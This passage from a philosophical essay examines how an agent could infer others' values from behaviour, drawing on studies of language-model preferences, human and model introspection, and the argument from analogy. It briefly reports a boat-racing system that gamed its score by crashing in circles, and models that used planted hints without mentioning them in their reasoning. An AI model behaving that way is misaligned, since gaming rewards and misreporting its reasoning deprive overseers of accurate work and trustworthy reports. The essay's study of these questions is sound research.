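This is convincing for beliefs, because a belief is supposed to match something, and we can check whether h₂ tracks Bob's cards. We cannot check a preference in the same way, since wanting money is not a prediction that the cards could refute. Once we know what h₂ means, we can infer what Alice wants from the "above" or "below" in the program, but only if we assume that she acts sensibly on what she expects. If she wanted money but had the last step of her reasoning backwards, she would run the same code as if she wanted to lose.

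### Values that designers write in

For some agents, the designers' intentions determine what the agent values. A program that plans a driver's route might give each route a number and pick the route with the smallest. If the number is a cost, the program competently avoids long journeys. If it is a reward, the program values long journeys and always makes the worst possible choice. The code is the same on both readings. The first is correct because the programmers meant the number to represent travel time and meant the program to keep it low.

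No one can say better than the programmers what the number is for, so this agent's reward function is about as settled as one can be. It may still differ from what the programmers wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a system whose designers wanted it to race a boat in the game CoastRunners, but rewarded it for its score. The system found that it could score highly by crashing round in circles, and it never finished the course.

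An observer with a designed reward function could start projecting its values onto others without making a normative assumption of its own, because its designers would already have made one by deciding which of its tendencies were values. The observer would then apply that decision to people its designers had never met.

### Values that come from training

The boat was a trained system, so strictly its score was only a training signal. Training adjusts a system until it earns a high score, but the system may have learned to pursue something else that usually went with a high score. Training also does not leave behind a labelled variable that holds the goal.

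Language models illustrate the difficulty. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose between tasks and then carry out the ones they chose. In one experiment, each model chose whether to do a task a set number of times or twice as many. When tasks had outputs of the same length, the models usually chose the smaller number more often for tedious work, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative work, such as inventing metaphors. This difference was larger in more capable models. Wang and colleagues find it hard to explain by training objectives, since developers train models to be helpful and users want help with tedious work. They had no access to the models from before this training, so they could not trace the tendency's origin.

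The best-known evidence that such choices amount to values comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they preferred, drawing the pairs from a list of 500 outcomes that included "You receive a pet parrot". They presented each pair in both orders and repeated the questions, then fitted a statistical model that gives each outcome an average utility and a spread around it. Under this statistical model, a language model should choose the outcome with the higher average more often when the gap between the averages is larger relative to the spreads. Larger language models' choices fitted this pattern more closely. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models "in a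 meaningful sense".

The low rate of cycles is good evidence that the choices follow a ranking, but it isn't evidence that the ranking runs from what the model values most to least, because the reversed ranking fits the choices equally well.

Even the claim that a single ranking guides a model's behaviour has weaker support outside the original format. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option a little over 60% of the time. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares preferences fitted to models' answers with the choices the same models made in the last round of economic games, where they had no later moves to plan for. The fitted preferences often failed to predict those choices, most consistently on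 how much money the models earned for themselves.

A more direct test is whether a model works harder for an outcome that it ranks highly. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted rankings of outcomes for seven models, which predicted 94.4% of choices not used in the fitting. They then told the models that if their essay or translation won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. Judges who did not know which outcome was on offer preferred the work done for a high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. The models had room to do better, since a plain instruction to make an effort improved the work in 25 of the 28. The result shows that a model's choice of one outcome over another in a questionnaire is a poor guide to whether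 that outcome motivates it to do anything else. It does not show that the rankings are meaningless, since a person might also care which charity receives a prize and write the same essay either way.

Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, are more sceptical. They told eight models to maximise their points by picking 1, 2 or 3. In most versions, picking 3 carried a penalty, such as shutdown or reduced computing power, at eleven levels of severity. In another version, picking 2 earned the model free time. Of 48 combinations of model and consequence, they count five with a coherent trade-off and 26 with none. However, a model that takes three points whatever the penalty might value the points, or following the instruction, more than avoiding the penalty. That preference would be coherent, but this experiment could not reveal it.

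### Which tendencies the analyst calls errors

Researchers who measure coherence have to decide which of a model's tendencies to treat as preferences. Many language models favour an option because of its position in the list. Wang and colleagues estimate this position bias and remove it before ranking the tasks. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) likewise separates coherence about economic content from sensitivity to "economically irrelevant features", such as position. Treating position as irrelevant is reasonable, since hardly anyone cares about being offered something first, but it relies on a judgement about what an agent could value that can't be derived from the models' choices.

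How position bias is treated affects the results. Wang and colleagues found that more capable models had fewer cycles when choosing which questions to answer, with a correlation of −0.67, or −0.60 when they left out the models with the strongest position bias. For choices among professional tasks, leaving those models out weakened the correlation to −0.25, which is indistinguishable from zero in a sample of 13. They prefer the results for all the models because they consider a model that chooses in cycles incoherent whatever the cause. Yet a model that consistently took the first option would be following a simple rule, and its choices would form cycles only if we described them by content alone.

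Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, tried to separate models' beliefs from their values in medical diagnosis. They asked four models how likely a patient was to have a condition. Separately, they asked each model to diagnose the patient as ill or healthy, or to defer the decision. They needed both answers because, as with Alice, different combinations of beliefs and values can lead to the same decision. They then assumed that each model minimises its expected loss, apart from random noise, and estimated how heavily it weighed a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral. Together with the models' stated probabilities, these weights matched 61% to 82% of decisions, depending on the model. The weights that the models reported when asked matched 24% to 60%.

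Yamin and colleagues then gave the models the correct probabilities. The models' estimated costs changed, as if they now treated deferring as worse, though only their beliefs should have changed if beliefs and values were separate parts of the decision. Predictions that held the costs fixed correlated weakly and negatively with the actual improvement (−0.26), while predictions that used re-estimated costs had a correlation of 0.75. In these models, the boundary between beliefs and values seems to depend partly on how one asks the question.

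*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a search for preferences inside a model, which is a step towards white-box knowledge. In Gemma-3-27B, an openly available model, the researchers found a direction in the network's internal activity that predicts which tasks it will choose. Pushing the activity for one task along this direction, and the activity for the other task against it, moved the chance that the model chose the first task from about 1% to about 99%. The direction therefore influences the model's choices as well as predicting them. But the researchers defined it by training it to give high scores to chosen tasks, so calling it a preference and not an aversion assumes that the model chooses what it prefers.

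They also found that when the model acted as its usual assistant, harmless tasks scored 4.52 higher than harmful ones on their scale. When they told it to play an evil character, harmful tasks scored 1.15 higher. They looked for a single set of preferences underlying all the characters and found no clear evidence of one. A language model that tried to project its own values would first have to settle whether those were the assistant's, the evil character's or some mixture. In both large studies, more capable models had more coherent preferences, so newer models may have more coherent preferences than the ones studied.

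### Settling what one values by deciding

A person can ask herself what she wants and act on her answer, which may give her an authority over her values that an observer lacks. The philosopher Richard Moran defends a view like this in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001). A woman asked whether she believes it will rain normally looks at the sky, not at her own past behaviour. Moran argues that people can answer many questions about their own attitudes in this way, by making up their minds about the subject itself. Their answers are then commitments as well as reports, and an observer cannot make those commitments for them.

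Moran's argument extends to planners and reward functions, though he does not write about them. Suppose Alice, still holding her cards, considers the sign-flipped account, on which she wants to be poor and is bad at achieving this. An observer can hold this account of her, but she cannot use it to decide what to do. If she calls *because* calling will frustrate her wish to be poor, then frustrating that wish is her aim, and she wants the money after all. The other degenerate accounts, which an observer can also hold, do not help her decide either. "I call because I usually call" gives her no reason to call now, and she can learn nothing from "whatever I do will be what I most wanted" until she has acted.

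This is the strongest reason to think that an agent's own values are better determined than another's. She gives a consideration its role by acting on it, so she doesn't need to find a label inside herself, but her answer must have some influence on what she does. In Yamin and colleagues' models, the reported costs often did not match the decisions, so the argument is weaker for those models than for a person whose conclusions usually guide her.

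But Alice's deliberation does not refute the sign-flipped account. The flipped planner contains the ordinary one, so the flipped account includes every thought she has while deciding, even the thought that money is worth having, and treats it as part of the planner. Her deliberation does give a reason to call something a value when she treats it as a reason for acting. That rule is sensible, and she can hardly avoid following it while she decides. It is still a normative assumption, even if no agent could deliberate without it, because it determines what counts as a value.

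The rule also does not determine a full reward function. Deciding that she prefers tea does not tell Ann how strong the preference is or how consistently she acts on it. Ann and Ben could both deliberate perfectly about tea and still disagree about which of them should give Dev the last cup.

### Where deliberation and desire come apart

Cleo, who says she prefers coffee but takes tea 88% of the time, is a harder case. Liking tea less cannot be her reason for choosing it, but she can take it because it is nearer and regret it afterwards. This is weakness of will, and under the deliberative rule she values coffee and the tea is a lapse. Most people would believe her if she lapsed one time in ten, but at nearly nine times in ten, many would suspect that she likes tea and only says she prefers coffee. Moran discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a gambler who has sincerely resolved to quit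 and is tempted at the table again. The gambler can treat his resolution as evidence of what he will do, though poor evidence given his record, or he can treat the question as still his to decide. For Moran, only the second is deliberation. But this does not settle how many broken resolutions it would take to show an observer, or the gambler himself the next morning, that he values gambling.

People also revise their accounts of themselves. Suppose a woman thinks carefully at twenty, concludes that she wants to be a lawyer, and becomes one. At thirty-five, she says that she never wanted it and was only trying to please her father. If deliberation settles what someone values, she did want to be a lawyer and has since changed. Accepting her claim that she was mistaken means rejecting the conclusion she reached at twenty by the same method. In *Figuring out what Alice wants, part I*, Armstrong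 proposes using regret as evidence, because it shows that things did not turn out as a person's own model led her to expect. The woman's regret might therefore favour her later account. He adds that we will probably draw on our own introspection to decide which behaviour counts as regret and when people speak truthfully. We would then be relying on our views of ourselves to choose between her two accounts.

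Disowned desires are harder still, because people do not find them by deliberating. Moran considers a patient in psychoanalysis who accepts on her analyst's evidence that she feels betrayed, but does not find the feeling when she asks herself whether anyone has betrayed her. She knows of it much as she would know of someone else's resentment. The deliberative rule excludes the feeling from what she values, which may be right in her case.

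Huckleberry Finn seems to be wrong about his own values. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck concludes that he ought to report Jim, who has escaped from slavery. He sets out to do it, finds that he can't, and thinks himself weak. He counts his respect for the law as a value and his loyalty to Jim as a failure to live up to it. Most readers think the loyalty is the better guide to what Huck cares about. They have no information about him that he lacks, but they disagree with him about which of his tendencies to count as his values. If Huck interpreted someone else who helped a fugitive the same way he interprets himself, he would see weakness there too.

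## What an agent must know about itself before it can project

People can use a decision process without being able to describe it, and some describe it wrongly. Huck, for example, protects Jim and then gives an account of himself that most readers reject. Projection, as set out so far, starts from the observer's description of its own planner and reward function, yet hardly anyone who guesses what a friend wants could write down either. So part of the inference probably works without self-knowledge, and the rest depends on how well people and machines know themselves.

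### Running one's own decision process for someone else

According to *simulation theory*, people often predict what others will do by using their own minds as a model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) dates the theory's modern form to two 1986 articles, by the philosophers Robert Gordon and Jane Heal. Alvin Goldman became an influential defender soon afterwards. On this theory, a chess player predicts her opponent's next move by imagining that she has the opponent's position, beliefs and aims, and then deciding what move she would make. Because she runs this process "off-line", she doesn't make the move herself but expects her opponent to make it.

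The rival view, *theory-theory*, is that people rely on a largely unconscious theory of how minds work. One of its laws might be that someone who wants an outcome, and believes an action will bring it about, will normally take that action. The philosophers Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols compare the two views to two ways of predicting how an aeroplane will fly. An engineer can calculate the answer from aerodynamics, or build a model and see what it does. On the simulation view, people don't need to build a model because they can use their own minds as one.

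If simulation theory is right, people can predict one another's mistakes without knowing that they make the same ones. Someone who tends to abandon long forms halfway can imagine filling one in, feel her patience run out, and predict that others will give up too, even if she has never noticed this tendency in herself. She makes the prediction by using her own planner, including its biases, so she doesn't need a description of how it works.

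She doesn't need to believe that other people resemble her either. Frank Jackson objected that she does, and that this belief would already be a small theory of other minds. Defenders of simulation reply that a process can depend on a fact without representing it, as salt dissolves because of its molecular structure. Her prediction will likewise be correct if p_k = p_o is true, whether or not she has ever considered it.

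But imagination does not reproduce every influence on a decision. Heal restricts simulation to steps that make sense given what a person thinks and wants. Imagining having taken a drug will not reveal how it affects someone who has, so an observer needs information about the drug. Tiredness seems similar. The observer in the restaurant orders the first dish on the menu when tired, but if it is well rested and merely imagines being tired, it may imagine ordering the dish it prefers. It may then conclude that a tired diner who orders the first dish likes that dish. To avoid this mistake, it would have to know how it behaves when tired, which it did not learn from the simulation.

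### From predicting behaviour to inferring values

A simulation predicts behaviour from wants, but an observer inferring values has to infer wants from behaviour. The observer can do this by trial and error. It imagines holding Alice's cards, supposes that it wants money, and checks whether it would call. Then it supposes that it wants Bob and checks again. Each time, it computes p_o(R) for a different reward function R, which it can do without knowing how p_o works.

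In each simulated trial, the observer changes only one thing about itself, so it must decide what to change. To explain why a woman buys more sweets at the checkout than it does, the observer can imagine either liking sweets more or being more impulsive. Both changes lead to the same purchase, so the observer cannot tell from the simulation which change is right.

To infer another agent's values, the observer must already have split its own states into values, which it varies, and the machinery of its rationality, which it holds fixed. Simulation theorists assume this split when they describe people as feeding imagined beliefs and desires into a decision-making mechanism. The observer also needs the split to set its own wants aside. A voter who finds one candidate obviously better will predict that her neighbour will choose the same one, unless she can tell which part of her reaction is her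 own preference and suppress it. People often fail to set their own states aside, for example when they assume that others know what they know.

Goldman and Gordon disagree about how people identify their own states. On Goldman's account, a person simulates someone else's state, introspects to recognise what kind of state it is, and attributes a state of that kind to the other person. He thinks introspection takes the neural properties of a state as input and outputs a category, such as "belief". Inferring someone's values this way would require introspection to distinguish wanting something from having a habit or an urge.

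Gordon thinks people can manage without introspection. To find out whether she believes that Manchester is bigger than Sheffield, a person asks herself whether it is. She can do the same while imagining that she is someone else. Gordon calls this an *ascent routine*. The philosopher Peter Carruthers objects that although the routine might work for beliefs, it is hard to see how it could reveal someone's goals, decisions or fears. One could extend it to wants by having her ask whether something is worth having, much as Moran's deliberator does. She would then find out what she considers worth having, but not where she goes wrong, because she is examining the thing she wants and not her own errors. For example, a shopper won't discover her weakness of will by examining a bag of sweets more closely.

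### What people can report about their choices

*Introspective access* is knowledge of one's own states by a route that outside observers do not have. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), a paper on language models, gives the example of hunger, which people notice without observing their own behaviour. To infer others' values from its own case, an agent needs access to what influenced its choice and whether that influence was a want, which are less obvious than hunger.

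The best-known evidence that people lack this access is Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one experiment, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was of the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered.

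Nisbett and Wilson suggest that features like the knit or the weave sound like better reasons than position for preferring a pair of stockings. A shopper who gives such a reason describes her tendency to pick whatever is on the right as a liking for a particular weave. In the terms used here, she assigns part of her planner to her reward function. If she projects that description onto other people, she will see their rightward choices as signs of taste.

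In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later named an example of some category. Learning "ocean–moon", for instance, was meant to make them more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. On average, the pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answers, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students remembered nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it. When asked whether the pairs had affected them, about a third said they probably had. But the number who reported an influence was not closely related to the number who had been influenced. For some words nobody reported an influence, and for one word more than twice as many students reported it as had probably been influenced.

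In a third experiment, students watched an interview with a teacher who was either friendly or cold. Those who saw the cold version disliked his appearance, mannerisms and accent, which were essentially the same in both versions. They said these features had made them dislike him, but in fact disliking him had made them dislike the features. Such a student might sincerely report that she values a certain kind of accent, then attribute the same taste to others.

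Nisbett and Wilson also asked people who had not taken part to predict how someone would react. These outsiders made much the same mistakes as the participants. In one experiment, removing a description of a messy crib from a passage of a novel made no measurable difference to the passage's emotional impact. Yet 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact, and those who had not read it predicted that it would. Nisbett and Wilson infer that both groups drew on shared theories about what usually causes what, and that the participants had no private source of information.

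The studies have weaknesses, some of which Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge. Shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. A word pair may have been only one cause of a student's answer, so a student who mentioned her mother's detergent could have been right about a more important one. The results also don't rule out that people could report accurately if they paid close attention at the right moment. Critics added that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the mental processes they claimed people couldn't access, and a reanalysis of Nisbett and Nancy Bellows's related experiment found clear evidence of access to them. The safest conclusion is that people often fail to detect minor influences on their choices and unknowingly replace them with plausible ones.

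People also underestimate their own errors relative to other people's. Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross named this the *bias blind spot* in 2002, after finding that students rated themselves as less prone to a range of biases than the average American. Someone with this blind spot who assumes that others decide as she does will project a planner better than the one she actually has. When others make mistakes that she also makes, she will have to explain those mistakes as something they wanted.

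People can even be wrong about which option they chose. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap at once in 46 of 354 trials (13%). The detection rate was at most 26% even when it included swaps that participants said afterwards they had noticed. They did no better when the two faces were less alike.

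Independent raters found that the reasons people gave for choosing faces they had actually rejected were as detailed, emotional and confident as their reasons for choosing faces they had really picked. Some reasons applied only to the rejected face, as when someone who had picked a blonde woman said he had liked her dark hair. Others could only have come from the original choice, such as praise for a woman's smile when the woman in the swapped photograph looked solemn. The same researchers later secretly swapped samples that people had chosen by taste or smell. Participants noticed no more than a third of these swaps overall, and no more than half even for flavours as different as cinnamon-apple and grapefruit.

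These experiments involve quick choices with little at stake, and Johansson and colleagues draw no conclusion about what causes the effect. A preference between two strangers' faces may be so slight that there is little to remember, whereas people would presumably notice a swap in something important, such as their spouse or job. But the participants who missed a swap accepted that they had preferred the option they had actually turned down, and they defended that preference. For choices like these, a person's explanation is weak evidence of what she wanted even a few seconds earlier.

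### Self-knowledge as a theory of other people

If people explain their own choices the way an outsider would, perhaps they know themselves the same way they know others. Carruthers (2009) defends this view in *How we know our own minds*. He argues that people know their own attitudes by applying to themselves the ability they use to interpret others, which psychologists call *mindreading*.

If Carruthers is right, the observer's description of its own case already comes from a general theory of how people think. This would reverse the direction of the self-derived prior, in which the observer starts with its own case and extends it to other people. "Others decide as I do" would then amount to "others decide as I take people in general to decide", and starting from the self would add little.

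Carruthers argues partly from which abilities occur together. If people had to introspect to understand others, as in Goldman's three stages, introspection should have developed first. There should also be people who can introspect normally but cannot read other minds, because only the last step is damaged. Carruthers finds no creatures that developed introspection alone and no people with this kind of damage. This counts against Goldman's version, but less against Gordon's, which does not require introspection.

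Defenders of introspective access replied that people could use the same mechanism and concepts to interpret themselves and others, but draw on different information, because they have a kind of access to their own states that they lack to anyone else's. Some cited research on autism in support, though they agreed with Carruthers that introspection does not come before mindreading. Their proposal fits the laboratory results reasonably well. A shopper may know first-hand that she likes the stockings on the right and still use an everyday theory of shopping to explain why.

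Even if Carruthers is right, part of the self-derived prior survives. An observer can still predict others by running its own decision process off-line, because the output comes from that process, whatever theory the observer has of it. But the theory supplies the labels that mark one state as a want and another as a lapse, and the observer needs those labels to infer values from behaviour. Nisbett and Wilson trace people's explanations partly to rules and assumptions from their culture. If they are right, an observer that believes it found the distinction between wants and lapses by looking inward may have learned it from the people around it.

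### What language models can report about themselves

Introspective access is easier to test in language models because researchers can alter a model's internal states and compare its reports with those of other models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines the hypothesis that models have such access as the claim that, with suitable prompting, a model can report internal variables that an outsider could not reliably recover from its behaviour. Accurate reports alone do not establish this, since an outsider might have made them too.

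In an early test described in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Binder and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model (trained it further on new examples) to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. It did so better than a second model trained on records of the first one's behaviour, which suggests that the first model had some information that the records did not contain. But it predicted only what it would do, and a person can know that she will have a second glass of wine without knowing whether it will be a pleasure or a lapse.

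Song and colleagues found no such advantage on two other tasks. In one, models judged whether sentences were grammatical. A model's judgements matched the probabilities it assigned to the sentences no better than they matched another model's probabilities. The other task concerned *temperature*, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. An earlier study had reported that a model could identify its own temperature after writing a sentence, but Song and colleagues found that models judged their own temperature no better than they judged other models' temperatures. According to In-Context Neurofeedback, the models were relying on surface cues that any reader could use.

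Temperature resembles the number β from the tea example, since a higher temperature makes a model pick its most probable word less consistently. Failing to identify it is therefore like Ann not knowing how consistent she is. But a model's software usually applies the temperature after the network has finished calculating, so the network may have contained no information about it. The failure on grammar is stronger evidence of limited self-knowledge, because the network itself calculated those probabilities.

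Plunkett and colleagues studied something closer to values in *Self-Interpretability* (2025). They fine-tuned models on many examples of decisions that followed randomly generated weights, which set how much each attribute of the options counted. When asked how heavily they would weigh each attribute, the models could answer effectively, although the examples never stated the weights and the models could not have inferred random weights from common sense. Training the models to report some of the weights correctly made them better at reporting others, including weights that the fine-tuning had not shaped.

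*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) describes a similar set-up. A model learns, for example, how a character called Gregor Samsa chooses between washing machines, giving one weight to noise, another to price, and so on. The researchers never train the model to report these weights. They estimate the weights from its choices, compare them with the weights it reports, and call the correlation *faithfulness*.

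Even a perfectly faithful report would not separate values from errors, because it is scored against a standard derived from choices, and the sign-flipped account of the character fits those choices equally well. A correlation also ignores the overall size of the weights, so the report could score perfectly without revealing how consistent the character is. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) notes that an outsider who could sample a model's choices could estimate such weights too. The model can summarise its own behaviour without sampling it first, which would save a projecting observer from having to watch itself.

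Other experiments test whether a model can detect a state that researchers have placed inside it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey requires that a model's report be accurate, that the model not simply infer it from its own earlier output, and that it recognise the state internally before describing it. He tested this by *concept injection*, adding the pattern of activity associated with a concept while the model was processing something unrelated, and asking whether it noticed anything. The best model he tested identified the concept in about one trial in five. This is direct evidence that a model can access an internal state, though not reliably. But detecting the concept "money" would not show the model whether it wanted money, expected it, or was merely thinking about it.

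In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops Claude, reported a broader kind of access. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a technique for finding the representations that a model is ready to put into words at a given moment. The model can report these representations, deliberately call them up and hold them, use them in unspoken reasoning, and pass them on to other computations. The term "global workspace" comes from a theory of human consciousness in which a small part of the brain's activity becomes available for report and reasoning. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, discuss the finding in light of that theory and note that the representations lie in a band of intermediate layers.

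The result makes it more plausible that a model's reports can draw on something inside it, but it also suggests a limit. Gurnee and colleagues observe that people have access to only a small part of what their brains do, and propose that something similar is true of models. If a model's tendency to choose the first option in a list arises outside the part it can report on, the model could have no access to that bias even if it had excellent access to its reasons. It would then be in much the same position as the shoppers with the stockings.

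Researchers have also trained models to describe their own internal activity, and found that a trained model does this better than other models can describe it. *Can LLMs Introspect?* attributes this advantage to architecture, since a model already works with its own internal representations, while another model must first translate them. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026), which reports training of this kind, takes no position on whether models have privileged access without it. For projection, the cause of the advantage matters less than what it covers. An accurate description of one's own activity would be useful whatever its source, but it would not show which parts of that activity are values.

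When models describe themselves without such training, they can be badly wrong. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) compares how strongly models agreed with statements about their dispositions with what they did in matching scenarios. The relationship was inconsistent, and for several traits, higher self-ratings generally went with less of the behaviour. Models also explained individual answers poorly. When researchers planted hints in a question, models used them but mentioned them in their written reasoning only a minority of the time, according to *Agentic Large Language Models*, which draws the parallel with Nisbett and Wilson. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) argues that language models' self-descriptions are generic, as one would expect if they were applying a theory of models in general.

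A gap between what a model reports about itself and how it behaves does not show which of the two reflects its values. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) takes from economics the distinction between *stated* preferences, which often express ideals or socially approved answers, and *revealed* preferences, which appear in choices. A model that claims to be more patient than its choices suggest may have misdescribed itself, or it may have correctly described what it values and failed to live up to it. To decide between these explanations, someone has to judge which of the model's tendencies are errors.

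### How much self-knowledge projection needs

An observer can predict what someone will do without introspective access, as long as its decision process is similar to theirs and it can run that process on an imagined situation. To infer what someone wants, it must also be able to imagine having different wants while everything else stays fixed. If its imagination leaves out some of its errors, such as those caused by tiredness, it must know about them in some other way. Its account of itself only needs to cover whatever affects the choice it is trying to explain.

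An agent could get much of this knowledge from outside. An experimenter could swap the stockings and tell the shopper that she favours those on the right. She could then allow for this when she interprets other people, without introspecting. But this self-knowledge is ordinary evidence about one agent, who happens to be the observer. Similar experiments on the other person, if possible, would show more directly how that person decides, and the observer's own case would no longer offer any special advantage.

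The experiments on language models can test self-reports because researchers can check them against the weights that produced the choices or the concept they injected. Testing whether an agent knows which of its tendencies are values and which are errors would require a list of its values, which nobody can supply in the same way. Researchers could build a split between values and errors into an agent and score its answers against that, but the split would be their own choice.

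### When the observer is wrong about itself

Some errors in self-description matter less than others. Ann chooses tea 88% of the time, and thinks this is because her preference for tea over coffee is 1 and her consistency is 2. Suppose her preference is really 2 and her consistency 1. If Dev's consistency is also 1, she will underestimate his preference by half, putting it at 0.42 when it is 0.85. But because she has halved her own preference too, she still correctly concludes that she cares more about tea than Dev does, and her decision about the last cup does not change.

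A bias that the observer does not know about can do more damage. Suppose a shop displays brand A on the right and brand B on the left, and being on the right multiplies the odds of choosing a brand by four, for both the observer and the shoppers. One shopper would choose B twice as often as A if position had no effect, but in the shop she chooses A twice as often as B. An observer that knows about its own bias to the right can divide her odds of choosing A by four and recover her preference for B. An observer that thinks it judges by quality alone will conclude that she prefers A by two to one.

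The mistaken observer's account of itself also fits its own behaviour in this shop. If it likes the two brands equally, it takes A 80% of the time and concludes that it likes A better. Watching more shoppers will not reveal the mistake, because the same bias affects their choices. The observer could discover it by moving the brands. With B on the right, the shopper would choose B eight times as often as A, but the observer would expect her to keep choosing A.

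This experiment would show that position matters, but not that its influence is an error. The observer could instead conclude that it and the shopper both like having things on the right, and the eight-to-one odds would be the same.

Cleo's case is more extreme, since no rearrangement of the drinks would show whether she is reversing the preferences of everyone she interprets. If she is, other people might correct her by describing themselves differently. But those who share her theory of how people choose would make the same mistake about themselves and tell her she had understood everyone correctly.

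## "Others decide as I do" as an inference from one case

An observer that described itself perfectly would still know only how one agent decides. To interpret Alice or Dev, it needs the bridge assumption that others decide as it does. If that assumption is a factual claim about other people, evidence should count for or against it. The observer's own case is evidence of a sort. Philosophers have long argued about how much a single case like this can support, and psychologists have measured how much people rely on their own case when judging others.

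### The argument from analogy

Philosophers usually discuss a more extreme question, the *problem of other minds*, which is what justifies anyone's belief that other people have thoughts and feelings at all. John Stuart Mill answered it in 1865 by reasoning from his own case. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds*, he infers that other people have feelings for two reasons. They have bodies like his, and he knows that his own feelings depend on having such a body. They also behave in ways that he knows feelings cause in his own case. This *argument from analogy* stayed popular into the twentieth century, when Bertrand Russell, among others, used it.

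The bridge assumption is stronger than Mill's conclusion. He wanted to show only that other people have minds, and people with minds can decide in very different ways. But the inference has the same form. An agent finds a link in itself between what it wants and what it does, and expects the same link in others. The objections to Mill's argument therefore also apply to projection.

The most persistent objection is that the argument generalises from one case. An earlier version of the same entry, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* (2005), describes A. J. Ayer's answer that a person observes a great many links between her mental states and her behaviour, in many different circumstances. Hyslop and Jackson replied that these observations all come from one person, so they are compatible with some other human bodies having no mental states at all. This reply is even more damaging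 to the bridge assumption. Ann may have watched herself choose drinks ten thousand times and learned a great deal about how she chooses, but she has still observed only one person's choices, so she can't tell from them how much people differ.

Hyslop and Jackson defended the argument differently, holding that one case is enough if it establishes a causal link. In one of their examples, scientists reasoned by analogy from helium's characteristic spectrum on earth to its spectrum on the sun. The inference works because one sample of helium is much like another. The observer wants to know whether people are as uniform in how they decide, and so cannot assume that they are.

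In 1995, Hyslop added that the argument should rely on the principle that like causes have like effects. If physical states of my body cause my mental states, similar physical states should cause similar mental states in other people. The argument should not rely on the reverse principle, that like effects have like causes, because someone else's behaviour might have a different cause from one's own. An observer of choices has a further reason to avoid the reverse principle, since very different planners can produce the same behaviour. Similar brains would be better evidence of a shared planner than similar choices, and common ancestry gives some reason to expect similar brains.

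Critics also objected that nobody could check the conclusion, because nobody can experience another person's mental states as that person's. Hyslop and Jackson replied that if nobody can verify the conclusion, nobody can refute it either, so the two cancel out. A choice can refute the bridge assumption, however, but cannot confirm it, as with the tired diner.

Norman Malcolm, following Ludwig Wittgenstein, rejected the premise that a person learns from her own case what thoughts and feelings are. Wittgenstein argued that if she alone could say whether she had applied a word like "pain" correctly, then "whatever is going to seem right to me is right", and the word would have no correct use. A defender of projection need not accept this radical view about language, but it describes Cleo's position quite well. She classes her tea-drinking as a lapse, and if her impression is the only standard,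 nothing could count as getting the classification wrong.

### Explaining other people's behaviour

Many philosophers now prefer to argue that mental states are the best explanation of other people's behaviour, much as electrons are the best explanation of certain experimental results. Pargetter, who defended this view in 1984, found alternative explanations implausible, such as God working other people like puppets, or other people having mental states entirely unlike one's own. Because the argument does not start from the observer's own case, it avoids the objection about generalising from one case.

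Inference to the best explanation can also establish that creatures who think and feel differently from oneself have minds, which its supporters count as an advantage. This is a disadvantage for the bridge assumption that others decide as I do, because an argument that works equally well for unfamiliar minds gives no particular reason to expect a mind like one's own. The observer also needs a standard for deciding which explanation of a choice is best, and simplicity, the usual candidate, does not even distinguish a plausible planner-reward pair from its sign-flipped counterpart.

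In *Extrapolating other consciousnesses*, Negro and Mudrik combine the two arguments. They ask what could justify attributing consciousness to systems unlike healthy adult humans, such as animals, infants and AI systems. Any such inference goes from a well-understood *source* to a poorly understood *target*, and it faces two difficulties. The *extrapolator's circle* is the risk of assuming that the target has a feature in order to show that it does. The *problem of difference* is that source and target are never exactly alike, so the inference requires knowing which differences matter, such as those that prevent an account of human digestion from applying to cows.

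Negro and Mudrik argue that inference to the best explanation is circular when applied to other systems. Suppose a theory built on humans links some behaviour to consciousness. Using it to explain the same behaviour in another system assumes that the link holds there, which is what the argument was supposed to show. Analogy avoids this circularity, but similarity alone does not show which differences between the systems are relevant. They propose *analogical abduction*, which combines the two forms of argument so that each makes up for the other's weakness. They consider this the best method available, but accept that current theories of consciousness are not good enough for it to settle whether another system is conscious.

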